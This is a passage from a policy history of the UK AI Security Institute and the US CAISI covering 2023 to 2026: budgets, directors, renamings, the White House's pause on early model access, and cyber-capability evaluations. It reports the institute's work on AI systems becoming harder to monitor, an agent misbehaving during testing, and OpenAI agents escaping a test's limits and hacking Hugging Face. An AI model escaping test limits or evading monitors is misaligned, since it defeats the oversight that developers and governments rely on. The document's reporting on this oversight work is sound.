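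Neither Starmer nor Burnham appears to have cut the institute's budget. In 2023 Emran Mian, a DSIT official, had told MPs to expect the institute's funding, which worked out at about £50 million a year, to continue until the end of the decade. Labour could have dropped this Conservative promise, as it dropped the Edinburgh supercomputer.

Labour's Spending Review of June 2025 set research budgets for the four years from April 2026, and DSIT reports that its share includes £240 million for the institute. That is £60 million a year, a fifth more than the Conservatives had promised, though inflation will offset part of the increase.

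DSIT's spending summary for 2025–26, the financial year between the two settlements, has no line for the institute. The broad heading that probably included some of the Taskforce's costs fell from £226.7 million in 2023–24 to £198 million in 2025–26, but it also covers digital and broadcasting programmes, so the fall is weak evidence about the institute's funding. That funding may have dipped in 2025–26, but a serious cut is unlikely because the institute was hiring quickly.

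The institute may have been safe from cuts partly because it was cheap. Its £240 million is about 0.4% of DSIT's £58.5 billion research budget for those four years, and a fifth of what the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) will receive. In August 2024, a chancellor looking for savings could save £800 million by cancelling a supercomputer that had not been built. Closing the institute would have saved far less and lost a team that had taken a year to recruit.

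| | Under Sunak, to July 2024 | Under Starmer, July 2024 to July 2026 | Under Burnham, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £100 million for April 2023 to March 2025 | June 2025: £240 million for April 2026 to March 2030 | October 2026: a further £120 million |
| Technical staff | May 2024: just over 30 | 2025–26: over 100 | September 2026: Jade Leung gives up her post as chief technology officer |
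| Mandate | November 2023: test models, do safety research, share findings | February 2025: new name, crime research added, bias excluded | November 2026: propose international standards and help other countries |
| Output | May 2024: first detailed test results and the Inspect software | November 2024: 16 models tested. December 2025: over 30 tested, first trends report | December 2026: study of how hard AI agents are becoming to monitor |
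| Access to models | Voluntary, and patchy | Voluntary, under agreements with the main developers | Voluntary, with an interruption in September and October 2026 |

### Staff and results under Starmer

The technical team grew from just over 30 people in May 2024 to over 100 about two years later, when DSIT wrote its report for 2025–26. This growth is the clearest evidence that the institute did not need Sunak, since researchers with better-paid alternatives could have left as soon as they thought the government had lost interest.

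The institute tested about 15 models a year in each of its first two years, though its team was much larger in the second. It had tested 16 by November 2024, a year after its launch, and techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) puts the total at over 30 in December 2025. The institute may have been examining each model more thoroughly, which would make sense as models became able to work on longer tasks. Many of the new staff also did research that a count of models does not include.

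The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, was the institute's first public analysis of how models had changed over two years of testing. It presented combined results instead of scores for each company's models. This gave the public more information than the institute had provided in its early months, without embarrassing developers by comparing their models.

Mian had meanwhile become DSIT's permanent secretary. In his statement in the annual report, he called the institute "the leading government capability in the world" for research on AI safety and security. Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Peter Kyle as technology secretary, did not mention it in hers, which covered growth zones, skills, quantum computers and children's safety online. A minister's introduction is short and political, so the omission doesn't mean she didn't care. But it fits a period in which the institute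 did well under officials who had worked on it from the beginning, though nobody claimed it as their main achievement.

The institute gained no legal power. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that, two years after Kyle promised a law, companies still had no duty to let the institute test their models. Labour kept Sunak's institute and, for the time being, his reliance on voluntary cooperation.

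### From safety to security

Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. He promised in that day's government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change". The same release called the institute "revitalised" and the announcement a "reset".

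On 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, that the institute's new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also thought the change matched what the public expected from such a body. In a written statement the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) added that the team had "always focussed on" these priorities.

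Some of the institute's work was new. A criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on subjects including how to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, on scientific abilities with both civilian and military uses. It would also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises the country on computer security.

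Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers publish the weights. The AI Security Institute later tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent Chinese models with published weights, and found that they were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

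Ministers excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work. Kyle told Onwurah that the institute "will not focus" on such issues, which sounds like a decision about the future, but in the written statement he wrote that its work "doesn't centre on" them, as if they had never been its focus. He said other parts of DSIT would deal with bias, through a competition for ways to reduce discrimination and through work on AI assurance, meaning checks that AI products are fit to use.

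The claim of continuity is mostly right about testing. None of the institute's published tests of April 2024 measured bias. But bias had been part of the wider programme, as the demonstration about social class at Bletchley and the recruitment of Rumman Chowdhury showed. Meyer (2025) noted in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had also invited grant applications on such subjects. Hogarth said at the renaming that the focus had been on security "from the start", which fairly describes the main effort but omits the work on bias and related subjects.

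Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told Meyer that the change risked leaving "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. He doubted that the government still had a plan for the problems it had once given to its own AI institute. Kyle's answer, that other teams in DSIT would handle them, is reasonable if those teams have comparable expertise, but a competition for good ideas does not obviously replace researchers who can test an unreleased model.

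Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, had led Trail of Bits' work for the Taskforce in 2023, so she knew the institute's methods better than most critics did. She feared that superficial checks done in the name of security would help companies sell unready models to the armed forces, and she wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships. On the day of the renaming, ministers also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its model Claude in public services. A separate unit had negotiated the agreement, but the government was now both testing Anthropic's models and hoping to use them.

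### Whether work on loss of control continued

Meyer also wrote that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on the danger of AI "running amok". This turned out to be wrong, though it was a natural reading of a press release about criminals and weapons.

Kyle had told both Onwurah and Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them. In May 2025 the trade association techUK (2025) listed human control of AI systems, disruption to society and the manipulation of opinion among the institute's research areas. Even some of the institute's work on social effects continued after the change of name, and it later published a large study in the journal *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people.

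By 2026 control had become more prominent. In May the AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a report on how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. On 2 December it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which describes the subject as a priority research area. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another, reading both its actions and its written reasoning about what to do next. This works only if the monitored model's actions and reasoning reveal what it is really doing. Tests before release suggested that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening.

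The institute had reason to take loss of control seriously, since one of the recent incidents in which AI agents misbehaved had happened during its own testing. Work on the problem therefore continued under Starmer and then Burnham, although ministers did not put it in the headline in February 2025.

### Pleasing Washington or carrying on

Meyer thought the renaming was part of a British strategy of falling into "lockstep" with Donald Trump, and the timing supports this view. Trump had returned to office in January and quickly cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI. At the Paris AI summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he was not there to talk about AI safety, and both Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. Days later, Kyle spoke in Munich and removed the word "safety" from the institute's name.

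The reference to freedom of speech seems meant to reassure people who suspected that AI safety was another name for censorship, a common suspicion among American Republicans at the time. Freedom of speech had never been a prominent part of the institute's work, so there was little need to rule it out.

The case for continuity rests on the institute's work before and after it was renamed. The director of GCHQ had joined the Taskforce's advisory board in September 2023, when Biden was president. The institute's tests in 2024 were already largely about security, and its work on loss of control continued after the renaming. Britain also did not copy the new name from the United States, which renamed its own institute only in June 2025.

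Both accounts can be true, because a government can describe the same work differently for a new audience. The name and the remark about free speech were probably chosen partly with Washington in mind, but the government does not seem to have changed the institute's money, staff or most of its research for the same reason. Any goodwill Kyle won did not protect the institute's access to American models when the White House intervened 19 months later.

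### New directors and Sunak's old advisers

Adam Beaumont became the institute's director in 2025. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) wrote that he had joined only a few months earlier. The online encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute* describes him as interim director and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ. His appointment fitted the institute's new emphasis on security.

By September 2026 Henry de Zoete, Sunak's former adviser on AI, had returned to government as a civil servant and was the institute's director. By November he shared the title with Nate Burnikell. Officials normally fill such posts on merit, without ministers choosing the winner, so the appointment does not prove what Burnham thought of him. Even so, a former Vote Leave campaigner and adviser to a Conservative prime minister was running the institute under Labour, and few people can have thought of it by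 then as one party's project.

Jade Leung, who had joined the Taskforce from OpenAI in 2023, was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, first for Starmer and then for Burnham. Although the institute had apparently lost its formal reporting line to the prime minister, one of its leaders could still speak to him directly. This weakens any claim that the institute prospered under Starmer without help from Downing Street.

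Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, a separate body from the 2023 unit of almost the same name. The government said it would appoint a new AI adviser to the prime minister in due course.

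Burnham also changed the departments around the institute. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, now attended Cabinet and worked for both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. On paper, this put AI closer to the centre of government than it had been under Starmer. The two departments jointly published *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech he gave at Imperial College London on 12 October. At the end of November the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT, though the page may have been out of date.

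### Matt Clifford goes to Anthropic

Matt Clifford, who had advised both Sunak and Starmer on AI, took a job with Anthropic in 2026. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, although much of the research it funds involves AI.

Onwurah objected on 4 September in the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She described the Anthropic job as a global lobbying role and called holding it alongside the chair "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made before letting him keep the chair, and how they would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two organisations. She also asked whether the government thought any conflict was too serious to manage by having someone sit out particular decisions. She requested answers by 18 September.

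Her questions were about ARIA, and Clifford no longer had a post at the institute. But he knew from the 2023 negotiations what officials had asked Anthropic for and what they had conceded. That knowledge becomes less useful over time, and so few people understand both government and frontier AI that some will always move between the two. Still, Clifford could expect to lead a public body while Anthropic paid him, an awkward contrast with 2023, when the government had required Hogarth to sell his Anthropic shares.

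In the same letter, Onwurah asked whether ministers still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or were considering new legal requirements. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Seventeen days without early access

On 24 September 2026 Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American policy on computer security. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

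A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models. The official also gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". Models that are very good at hacking can find flaws in government computers, so a country might sensibly want to fix its own systems before anyone else has the models. That supports a short delay, but it is a less convincing reason to keep out a close ally whose testers might find different flaws.

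Before the request, in July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Stan writes that earlier in the year the government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from the British institute. It said that only certain American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the American government to widen access as quickly as possible. De Zoete acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model for British testing. OpenAI declined to comment, and it is unclear whether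 the company withheld any models.

The White House then reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, relays an 11 October report in the Telegraph that American developers could again give Britain early access to their models without getting into trouble with the administration. Reuters saw a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

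Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The institute probably went without early access for longer, at least to Anthropic's models, because the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico's report. The practical damage was still limited to perhaps two models. The harm to confidence was more lasting, because the institute had spent three years building relationships with companies and then found that a third party could suspend those relationships with a request.

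Political support in London could do little to prevent this. Burnham had met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before the story appeared. The institute had more staff and money than ever, experienced leaders and a prime minister who had promised to put AI at the top of his international agenda. But the companies were American and subject to their own government. A British law requiring access would not have solved the problem either, because the companies would then have had to disobey one government or the other.

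Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the institute should rely less on early access. They suggested that it help British companies that check AI products, for instance by making Inspect a standard tool for the industry, and that it study how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Both would be useful and could be done without Washington's permission. But the institute's advice to ministers is valuable largely because the institute has seen models that other people have not, and work on industry standards could not easily replace that.

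### New money and a warning to Burnham

The institute received its largest known funding increase under Burnham. On 24 October 2026, ministers announced a package of AI measures in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the package included another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which would use AI to detect and track biological threats.

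The extra money alone is more than the £100 million the Taskforce started with. If ministers spread it over the four years of the existing settlement, the institute will have an average of £90 million a year, 50% more than it had expected. If they spend it sooner, the annual increase will be larger but end sooner.

Larger totals also appeared in the news, but they cover much more than the institute. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported that John Healey, the chancellor, had put more than £700 million into AI safety and British technology firms in his Budget of 28 October. Downing Street later spoke of £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The institute's £120 million is about a sixth of the £700 million.

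Burnham took up the subject himself a month later. On 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell briefed him on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The next day he read parts of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Byrne, the MP who had asked him about AI, included the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

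The two directors wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that this was speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement. They believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. They also warned, in a passage that appears in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems.

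A year and nine months after ministers removed "safety" from its name, the institute warned the prime minister about loss of control, and he repeated the warning in public. He had also spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days before the hearing. As in May 2023, people close to the technology had warned a prime minister, but this time he also had a government institute that could assess their warnings.

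In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He wanted the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and he offered its expertise to other countries. He told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and might work inside the AI companies. Working there would help with the experiments that Geoffrey Irving had said testers could carry out only inside the companies.

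Burnham gave Sunak credit for founding the institute, which he called "a global asset". He called the speed at which AI had become a prominent issue since July "unbelievable". Unlike Sunak, Burnham had events to respond to as well as forecasts. More AI-assisted cyberattacks were reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. An attack that he believed had involved AI had just forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline.

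Rising alarm therefore explains the new money and Burnham's personal interest well. It explains the Spending Review of June 2025 less well, when Labour put £240 million into the institute only four months after the Paris summit and before the hacking incidents of 2026. By then the institute had results, experienced officials to argue for it and a budget small enough to escape notice. In his announcement of 30 November, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but he did not announce a law requiring them to accept it.

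## The American institute, 2023–2026

The United States started with most of what Britain lacked. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta are all American, and many of the researchers Ian Hogarth tried to recruit in 2023 lived in California. The Biden administration also acted at almost the same time as Sunak, announcing its own AI Safety Institute in the week of the Bletchley Park summit. Despite these advantages, three years later the American institute had about an eighth of the British institute's budget and no permanent director, and White House officials had restricted what it could publish.

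### A small office inside a standards agency

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the institute in London two days later. The institute carried on when Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*. However, people often merge the order and the announcement, and according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the order established the institute.

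The Commerce Department had put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of about 3,400 people that writes technical standards and voluntary guidance. A law that took effect in January 2021 had already required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a congressional hearing.

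NIST was a sensible place for the institute because companies were used to working with it and it could not fine them. But the head of NIST and the commerce secretary stood between the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, and the president, whereas Hogarth had direct access to Sunak. The Commerce Department did not announce the institute's leaders until February 2024. By then the British institute had 23 researchers and had begun testing unreleased models.

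The American institute was short of money under Biden too. Araujo and colleagues put its budget for 2024/2025 at $10 million. Congress provided up to $10 million again for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The funding gap with Britain therefore began before Trump returned to office and continued under him.

The institute still attracted good people. Paul Christiano, who became its head of AI safety, had sat on the British Taskforce's advisory board in 2023. On 29 August 2024 the institute signed formal agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models, according to the EA Crux Project, an online wiki. Both companies had promised Sunak early access 14 months earlier.

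The American institute, with about a dozen staff, had obtained roughly the same access that Britain had won through a prime minister's personal attention. This supports the structural account, because companies have strong reasons to cooperate with the government that can regulate them and buy from them. But the British had probably made the American negotiations easier, because by August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had already worked out the terms on which they would let officials test a model.

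### What the cuts of early 2025 removed

The institute lost most of its political protection within weeks of Trump's return. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year, and Kelly announced her departure in early February. The administration then left the institute's staff out of the Paris AI summit.

On 19 February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, and that the institute was "gutted". This fear was reasonable because the administration was cutting federal jobs by dismissing people on probation, which usually covers the first year in a post. Meyer noted that most of the institute's staff were still on probation. The offices that ran the CHIPS programme of subsidies for semiconductor manufacturing and research were also new, so they were at risk for the same reason.

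The dismissals that Axios confirmed in March were much smaller.

| | Expected in February 2025 | Confirmed in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People dismissed at NIST | 497 | 73 |
| Share of NIST's workforce | About 15% | About 2% |
| CHIPS offices | 57% of staff working on incentives and 67% of those working on research | 42 people |
| AI Safety Institute | "Gutted" | No technical staff among the 73 |

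The other 31 people worked elsewhere in NIST, except perhaps for a few administrators at the institute. The institute's researchers kept their jobs in that round. The February report may have described a real plan that officials later scaled back. The Senate had confirmed Howard Lutnick as commerce secretary the day before the report appeared. About three weeks earlier, he had told senators that NIST had "some of the greatest scientists in the world". His praise gave him a reason to protect the researchers' jobs, though there is no evidence that he stepped in.

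Resignations are harder to count. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions departures without giving a number. The threat of dismissal may well have led some researchers to leave, since private companies wanted their skills. But Christiano was still there in July 2026. That month, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as the American centre. If that comparison refers to the British technical team of just over 100, the American centre had about 30 people, well above the dozen it had in October 2024.

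The institute's clearest loss was its director. It probably lost no researchers to dismissals and lost an unknown number to resignations, but it seems to have hired enough people afterwards to grow. American government testing did not end with the cuts of 2025, and articles that say it did are repeating a forecast that proved wrong.

### The first renaming

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Britain had taken "safety" out of its institute's name less than four months earlier. Peter Kyle had presented the British change as continuity, but Lutnick attacked past policy. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

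The testing continued despite this change of language. Lutnick told the centre to keep making voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security. He wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The British institute had tested for much the same dangers in April 2024.

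He also added work that had little to do with model safety. The centre would be the industry's main point of contact in government. It would compare American AI with that of rival countries, track the adoption of foreign systems, and check those systems for backdoors and foreign influence. Abroad, it would help the United States dominate international standards. It would also defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments, whereas Britain had never asked its institute to lobby against foreign laws.

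Lutnick's examples did not include loss of control, and he may have chosen the word "demonstrable" to exclude dangers that were still mostly theoretical. If so, the exclusion ended seven weeks later, when the White House recommended in its AI Action Plan of 23 July that the centre and two federal research funders prioritise research on how AI systems work and how to keep them under human control.

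The Action Plan gave the centre many other jobs, according to the House Science Committee. The centre would lead evaluations of whether frontier models could help with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. It would also help strengthen the government's response to AI incidents, protect critical infrastructure, write standards for highly secure data centres and gather intelligence on foreign AI projects. The White House also wanted it to study whether Chinese models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. This was a lot of work for a few dozen people, and the centre's regular appropriation did not rise to pay for it.

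By March 2026 the centre's stated priorities had shifted further. In a presentation that month, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas: the spread of AI through the American economy, an international environment that would favour American AI, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries. Britain's Taskforce had moved in the opposite direction in 2023, when it dropped its plans for adoption and took up safety research.

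In *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, Stanciuc (2026) calls the renaming "more than cosmetic". That is true of the centre's diplomacy and its service to industry, but less true of its testing. Its researchers published evaluations of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. They also asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely.

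### A director for four days and another for three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre, but he was out after four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports the department's account that officials picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Transformer reported that the White House had removed him, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic.

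The White House explanation is plausible. Earlier that year the administration had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The two versions are compatible, since a department that received such an instruction would probably present the decision as its own. A former job at Anthropic may have been enough to disqualify a candidate in Washington, whereas in 2023 the British government hired an Anthropic investor to run its Taskforce and made him sell his shares.

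The department gave the post to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In May he announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The department had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. xAI's participation was new, because Elon Musk's companies had not joined the other developers in offering to help the institute under Biden. The centre now nominally had wider access than ever. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website without explaining why, Transformer reported.

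Fall resigned on 20 July. Mitchell (2026), who broke the story in *SCOOP*, wrote that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would take over as acting head. Raman had been at NIST for less than two months. According to Quartz (2026), the department gave no reason for Fall's departure and promised a new director in the coming weeks. In early November the centre still had no permanent head, and Raman was running both it and NIST, which was roughly a hundred times its size.

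That summer the centre needed someone to ask for money, recruit people who had better offers and argue with a cabinet secretary. An acting director can keep tests going but is in a weak position to do those things.

### The dispute over who should test the models

By the spring of 2026 some of the most powerful people in Washington were worried about frontier AI. The immediate cause was Anthropic's Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to look for weaknesses in their own software. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, feared what Mythos might do to banks and other financial firms. He persuaded Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who had rarely dealt with AI policy before, to share his concern.

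On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that invited companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wide release. An earlier draft had reportedly proposed 90 days. The order also set up a classified process for measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks. Trump gave this job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, as Budd (2026), a Republican senator, noted in *CAISI Letter*. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

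The centre had been testing models for such abilities since the Biden administration. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some officials thought the order had given the centre's work to a new group. The order's supporters could reply that the NSA knows far more about real cyberattacks, and that Lutnick had limited the centre to unclassified evaluations. Britain had faced the same problem in 2023 and put the director of GCHQ on the Taskforce's advisory board, whereas the United States gave the secret part of the testing to the agencies that already had the expertise.

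The centre's results also seem to have had little effect on the largest decision of the summer. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, then lifted them after about two weeks. Its own centre had tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall had been briefed on what it could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle between advisers, cabinet members and business leaders who had influence with the president. Anthropic said publicly that the centre's researchers considered its safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The company had an interest in saying so, but if it reported their view correctly, the government imposed the restrictions without the support of its own testers.

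Congress had not required anyone to act on the centre's findings. The British institute also only advises, but its chief technology officer was then the prime minister's AI adviser, so its findings had a direct route to Downing Street. Fall had to compete for attention with Bessent, Wiles and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who disagreed among themselves.

### What the centre stopped publishing

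In early June, officials including Cairncross told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government put the executive order into effect. They worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

The centre continued some of its work after the order to pause. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model that the centre finished assessing on 8 July, a month after the order. On 23 July the American and British testers released a joint study of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. NIST later posted material on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and a guide to preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation.

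The Kimi K3 study was a proper evaluation, although the testers called it preliminary. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the testers first gave the model 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses and measured how far it got in turning each one into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The best models did so in about 20 of the 41 cases.

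The testers then ran Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The network had no defenders, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company.

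These later assessments are all of Chinese models, with American models' results included mostly for comparison. The halt therefore seems to have applied mainly to reports on American models, which the centre could test privately and before release. Those results are the hardest for anyone else to produce. They are also the most sensitive, so there is a fair case for keeping some of them secret. The centre could have published combined findings as a compromise, like those in the British trends report of December 2025.

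Even the reports on Chinese models became narrower. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in these models. The White House had asked for this research in its Action Plan a year earlier. Budd, a Republican, had complained in June, asking the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" and arguing that its public tests had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

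### More attention, the same money

Political attention increased again after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. In late September Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies and asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. In October he formed a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating the government's work on AI.

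The centre's regular budget stayed at $10 million. Transformer puts its real funding for the year at about $15 million, because it had also borrowed $10 million over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies update their technology. The British institute had almost six times that amount. The Associated Press calculated that the centre had about an eighth of Britain's budget, but it left out the loan. Both comparisons put British spending at $80–90 million a year. In October, British ministers announced an extra £120 million, about 16 times the centre's regular annual budget.

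There are signs that this affected the work. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none discovered by the American centre. This is not conclusive, since the centre may have reported flaws privately, and companies choose what to mention. Transformer may also favour a larger centre, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supports work on AI safety. It still considered the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington, so a lack of money and influence is a more likely explanation than a lack of ability.

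The centre therefore had plenty of attention in 2026 but not much political sponsorship. Trump and his advisers spent a lot of time on frontier AI and used their authority freely, through the executive order, the export controls and the safety pact. But the centre's funding did not increase to match, and neither director stayed. As a result, the government made more decisions about frontier models but did not gain many more people who could test them.

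This is partly due to the American system, in which a president cannot raise an agency's budget without Congress, while a British chancellor with a majority can quickly announce £120 million in funding. But Trump did not need Congress to keep Burns in his post, choose a successor to Fall or let the centre publish.

### The bill to put the centre into law

Like the British institute, the American centre has no law of its own. In 2024 the House Science Committee passed a bill for a similar centre, but it did not become law. On 25 June 2026 the committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte. The bill would write the centre's duties into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. It would also rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the initials CAISI.

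An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, along with another that would have removed a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Transformer reports that a House rule stopped the committee from exceeding $20 million. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, told colleagues that he supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill by adding it too early.

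The bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Some members of Congress have considered moving it to the Energy Department, which runs three of the world's fastest supercomputers and has long experience of secret research. Others have considered the departments of State and War. They worry that the Commerce Department's job of promoting economic growth may conflict with finding faults in American products. A broader draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would keep the centre in the Commerce Department but move it out of NIST, and let it license the private firms that audit AI models.

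Support also came from industry. In June OpenAI called on the government to strengthen the centre, perhaps because a company would rather deal with one competent tester than with several agencies that disagree.

Neither chamber appears to have passed Obernolte's bill by early December 2026. If it has not become law when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and he would have to reintroduce it. A law would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it recruit. But it would not have kept Burns in the job or prevented the halt in publication unless Congress also protected the director from dismissal or required the centre to publish its results.

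### Closer control by the White House

At the end of September the centre received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI. The centre's official NIST web page opens with the same role Lutnick gave it in 2025, but replaces "AI" with "SI".

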